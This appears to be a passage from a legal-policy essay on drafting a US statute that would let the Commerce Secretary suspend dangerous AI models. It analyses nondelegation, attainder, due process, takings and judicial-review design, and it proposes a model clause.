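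A statute that gives officials too much discretion can also be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine. Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive, so it must give officials an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers objected to charges that phone companies pay to fund service in poor and rural areas, arguing that Congress had put no limit on the amount the agency could raise. The Court upheld the scheme 6–3 because Congress had set out the policy the agency had to pursue and the boundaries of its power. The statute called for "sufficient" funding, which the Court read to mean neither too little nor too much.

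An emergency AI statute with a harm threshold and a list of factors should pass that test easily. A statute that let an official stop any model "in the national interest" would be more vulnerable to challenge, because the Court expects more guidance when a power is broader and the three dissenters wanted a stricter test. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the doctrine has an even smaller role in national security, but the government could not rely on that view to defend an order about domestic products.

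Congress should also avoid naming a company. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish identified people without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive. Laws that name a target can still survive. The D.C. Circuit upheld a ban on federal agencies' use of Kaspersky software in 2018, and the TikTok law in 2024, because it saw both as preventing harm rather than punishing. Using general criteria, such as what a model can do, avoids most of the dispute over attainder. The attainder ban applies to legislation, so an official may still issue an order to a single company under a general statute.

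### Hearings, speech, searches and payment

Due process requires a prompt hearing even after an emergency order. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary five days to answer, but the request fails if she does not answer. The bill does not require her to show the company her evidence. A better statute would require her to send it with the order. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because procedural due process protects only interests that a person already has.

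To survive a speech claim, the statute should require the narrowest effective measure and rule out orders based on a company's opinions. If an order forbids publication, the government should have to go to court and justify it promptly.

The Kill Switch Act lets officials check compliance through "on-site inspection" without mentioning a warrant or prior review. A company could challenge this under *Patel*, the hotel records case, which requires a chance for review before penalties. It might also object to the Secretary imposing the penalties herself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a securities regulator could not impose fraud penalties without a jury trial. Congress could avoid that dispute by having the attorney general sue for the penalties.

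The Kill Switch Act also contains no clause on compensation for takings, but that would not invalidate it, because courts assume that owners can still sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims unless Congress clearly bars such suits. A payment clause could make these suits easier by letting a company claim compensation while still challenging the order elsewhere, and by removing the rule that an explicitly prohibited seizure does not count as a taking.

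### Choosing a court

An exclusive-review clause prevents conflicting rulings like the two on Anthropic's designations. Existing laws differ in how much access they leave to the company.

| Law | Route | Time to file | Relief during the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement law, 41 U.S.C. § 1327 | D.C. Circuit | 60 days | Government disputes the court's power to grant a stay |
| TikTok law (2024) | D.C. Circuit | 165 days to challenge the law, 90 for an action under it | Not mentioned |
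| Emergency Price Control Act (1942) | Protest to the price administrator, then a special court | 60 days to protest, then 30 after a refusal | Temporary relief forbidden |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Optional request to the Secretary; D.C. Circuit | 48 hours for the request, 60 days for the court | The request does not pause the order |

None of the four gives the court a deadline for its decision.

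The procurement law lets a company challenge its exclusion in the D.C. Circuit but bars every other form of review, including bid protests, in which a company contests the award of a contract (govinfo's *Judicial review procedures*). The company can still bring constitutional claims, because the court must set aside an exclusion that violates a constitutional right (*Title 41 Public Contracts*).

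Going straight to an appeals court worked fairly well in the TikTok case, because Congress had given the company about nine months before the ban took effect and the main disputes were legal. It suits an overnight order less well. Appeals judges normally work from a written record and do not hear witnesses, so they are badly placed to resolve a dispute over whether a safety test was sound.

The wartime price law was the harshest. Albert Yakus, a Boston meat dealer, was on trial for selling beef above the legal price. The trial judge refused to let him argue that the price regulation was invalid, because he had never filed a protest with the price administrator. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6–3, reasoning that sellers had a fair chance to object through the special court, and that Congress could make them obey in the meantime because widespread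 disobedience would cause inflation. Justice Wiley Rutledge dissented. He accepted that Congress can keep a case out of a court, but argued that it cannot make a court convict someone without considering whether the rule is constitutional.

Supporters of a strong emergency power over AI companies can cite *Yakus* to argue that a company must comply first and litigate afterwards. But *Yakus* upheld price controls during World War II, and in 1978 Justice Lewis Powell doubted that the decision applied outside wartime. An AI model may also be obsolete within a year, so its developer has more to lose from waiting than most meat dealers had under those price controls.

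A drafter must also decide whether a company that missed the filing deadline can still dispute the order when the government sues for penalties. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case about junk faxes, the Supreme Court held that a trial court in an enforcement case can normally reject an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. The Kill Switch Act does not address this question. Letting the company dispute the order then would be fairer, especially if it had only days to find lawyers.

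### Claims that Congress cannot easily exclude

Congress has wide power over which courts hear which cases. In *Ex parte McCardle* (1869), the Supreme Court dismissed an appeal it had already heard, because Congress had repealed the law that allowed such appeals. But the prisoner still had another way to reach the Court. Closing every route to a constitutional ruling is much harder.

In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. A statute let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever he considered it "necessary or advisable". The Supreme Court held that these words gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision under the APA, but it allowed the employee's constitutional claims to proceed. The Court said Congress would have to be very clear to exclude such claims, because denying any forum for a serious constitutional claim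 would itself raise a serious constitutional question. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, noting that courts already refuse to hear some constitutional claims, such as when the government is immune from suit.

The Court has never fully settled that disagreement, so Congress might be able to exclude constitutional claims if the wording is explicit enough. Doing so in an emergency statute would be a poor choice, because the company would challenge the exclusion first, and a judge worried about its validity might suspend the order while considering it. The government would do better to allow those claims and insist on a quick decision.

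### Limiting the harm during the lawsuit

A statute can reduce what either side loses if the first decision proves wrong. The most important step is to seal model weights instead of deleting them. A company could encrypt one copy, keep it offline and give the court part of the key. The Kill Switch Act already requires a company under an order to preserve its weights. Thieves could still target a sealed copy, but deletion is justified only if nobody can secure the copy in time.

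Officials should also write down their reasons before they act. Even a single page would let a judge compare the original reasons with those that government lawyers offer later.

If emergency orders are short and must be renewed, officials have to look at the evidence again each time they renew one. A short order may expire before a court rules on it, but Congress can give the company a claim for money, which a court can still decide after the order ends.

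Limiting how long an emergency order lasts is safer than setting a deadline for a court to rule on it. In *Miller v. French* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a law that automatically suspended certain prison injunctions if a judge did not rule in time, but it left open whether a much tighter deadline would interfere with the courts' work. The Clean Air Act instead limits the order itself. In a pollution emergency, an order from the Environmental Protection Agency ends after 60 days unless the agency sues, in which case it lasts another 14 days, or longer if the court allows.

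### A model clause

The following clause combines these choices. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Text | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| **(a) Power.** The Secretary of Commerce may order a covered developer to suspend all or part of the sale, operation or training of a covered model, including inside the United States. | Major questions |
| **(b) Trigger.** The Secretary must first find in writing, citing evidence, that the model creates a substantial risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of $1 billion in damage, within 60 days, and that no milder measure would be enough. | Nondelegation; arbitrary action; excessive limits on speech |
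| **(c) Definitions.** The Secretary may define "covered model" and "substantial risk" by rule, considering a model's abilities, the likelihood and severity of harm, and the cost to users. A covered developer is anyone who trains a covered model. | *Loper Bright*; bill of attainder |
| **(d) Limits.** No order may penalise an opinion or the refusal of a government contract, or require anyone to erase weights. | Retaliation; irreversible loss |
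| **(e) Hearing.** The developer must receive the findings and evidence with the order, with a summary of anything classified. The Secretary must hear its objections within two days. | Due process |
| **(f) Court.** Within three days the Secretary must ask the federal trial court in Washington to confirm the order. The court may suspend or narrow it at any time and must consider every statutory and constitutional objection. | Prior restraint; *Webster* |
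| **(g) Expiry.** The order ends after 14 days unless the court confirms it. The court may extend that period once, by seven days. It may confirm an order for up to 30 days at a time, on new findings. | Delayed review; permanent emergencies |
| **(h) Records.** The developer must preserve weights and logs. Except during an attack, it may seek court review before any penalty for refusing an inspection or a demand for records. Existing law protects users' conversations. | Unreasonable searches |
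| **(i) Payment.** The developer may claim just compensation at any time, even if the order was unlawful. If a court finds it unlawful, the government must also pay proven losses of up to $5 million a day. | Takings; mootness |
| **(j) Exclusivity.** No other federal law authorises an order to stop the training or domestic use of a covered model because of its abilities. | Use of older laws to avoid these limits |

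If this clause had been in force on 12 June 2026, when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he would have needed written findings that Friday and a court filing by Monday. Without confirmation or an extension, the order would have ended on 26 June, four days before he withdrew it. He would also have struggled to meet the trigger if, as Anthropic said, other public models could find the same flaws.

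The clause would work better for the government if a new model were helping criminals disable hospitals. Officials could stop the model within the hour and present their evidence afterwards. The main danger is that a slow judge might let the order expire while the threat continued. The seven-day extension reduces that risk, and a longer one would reduce it further but could restrict the company for longer.

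### Would a stronger power be easier to abuse?

A doubtful legal basis gives a company bargaining power. In June, Anthropic could have argued that using a model is not an export. Under the model clause it would lose that argument, and a president acting with Congress's express approval would be in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. The dispute would then be mostly about facts, on which judges tend to defer to the executive. Presidents also tend to expand their use of emergency powers. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 partly to restrain presidents, who have since used it to declare dozens of emergencies.

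The best reply is that weak legal authority did not stop officials from acting in June. Without a well-drafted power, they would realistically keep using export law, which lets them wait for the company to sue. Part (f) shifts the burden of going to court to the government, and part (i) makes an unlawful order expensive. Part (j) would place an order under any other law in Jackson's weakest category of presidential power.

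Critics could object that judges might approve almost everything, since the court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance has historically granted nearly all the government's applications. But that court usually hears only from the government, whereas a developer would be in court with engineers who could dispute the evidence.

It is harder to prevent officials from threatening an order they never issue. A company might agree to new commitments just to avoid the order, and none of the clause's safeguards would apply. Congress could require the Secretary to report any such commitments to it within a week. It could also make the whole power expire after three years, as the Great American AI Act's framework requirements would, so a president who had misused the power would need new legislation to keep it.
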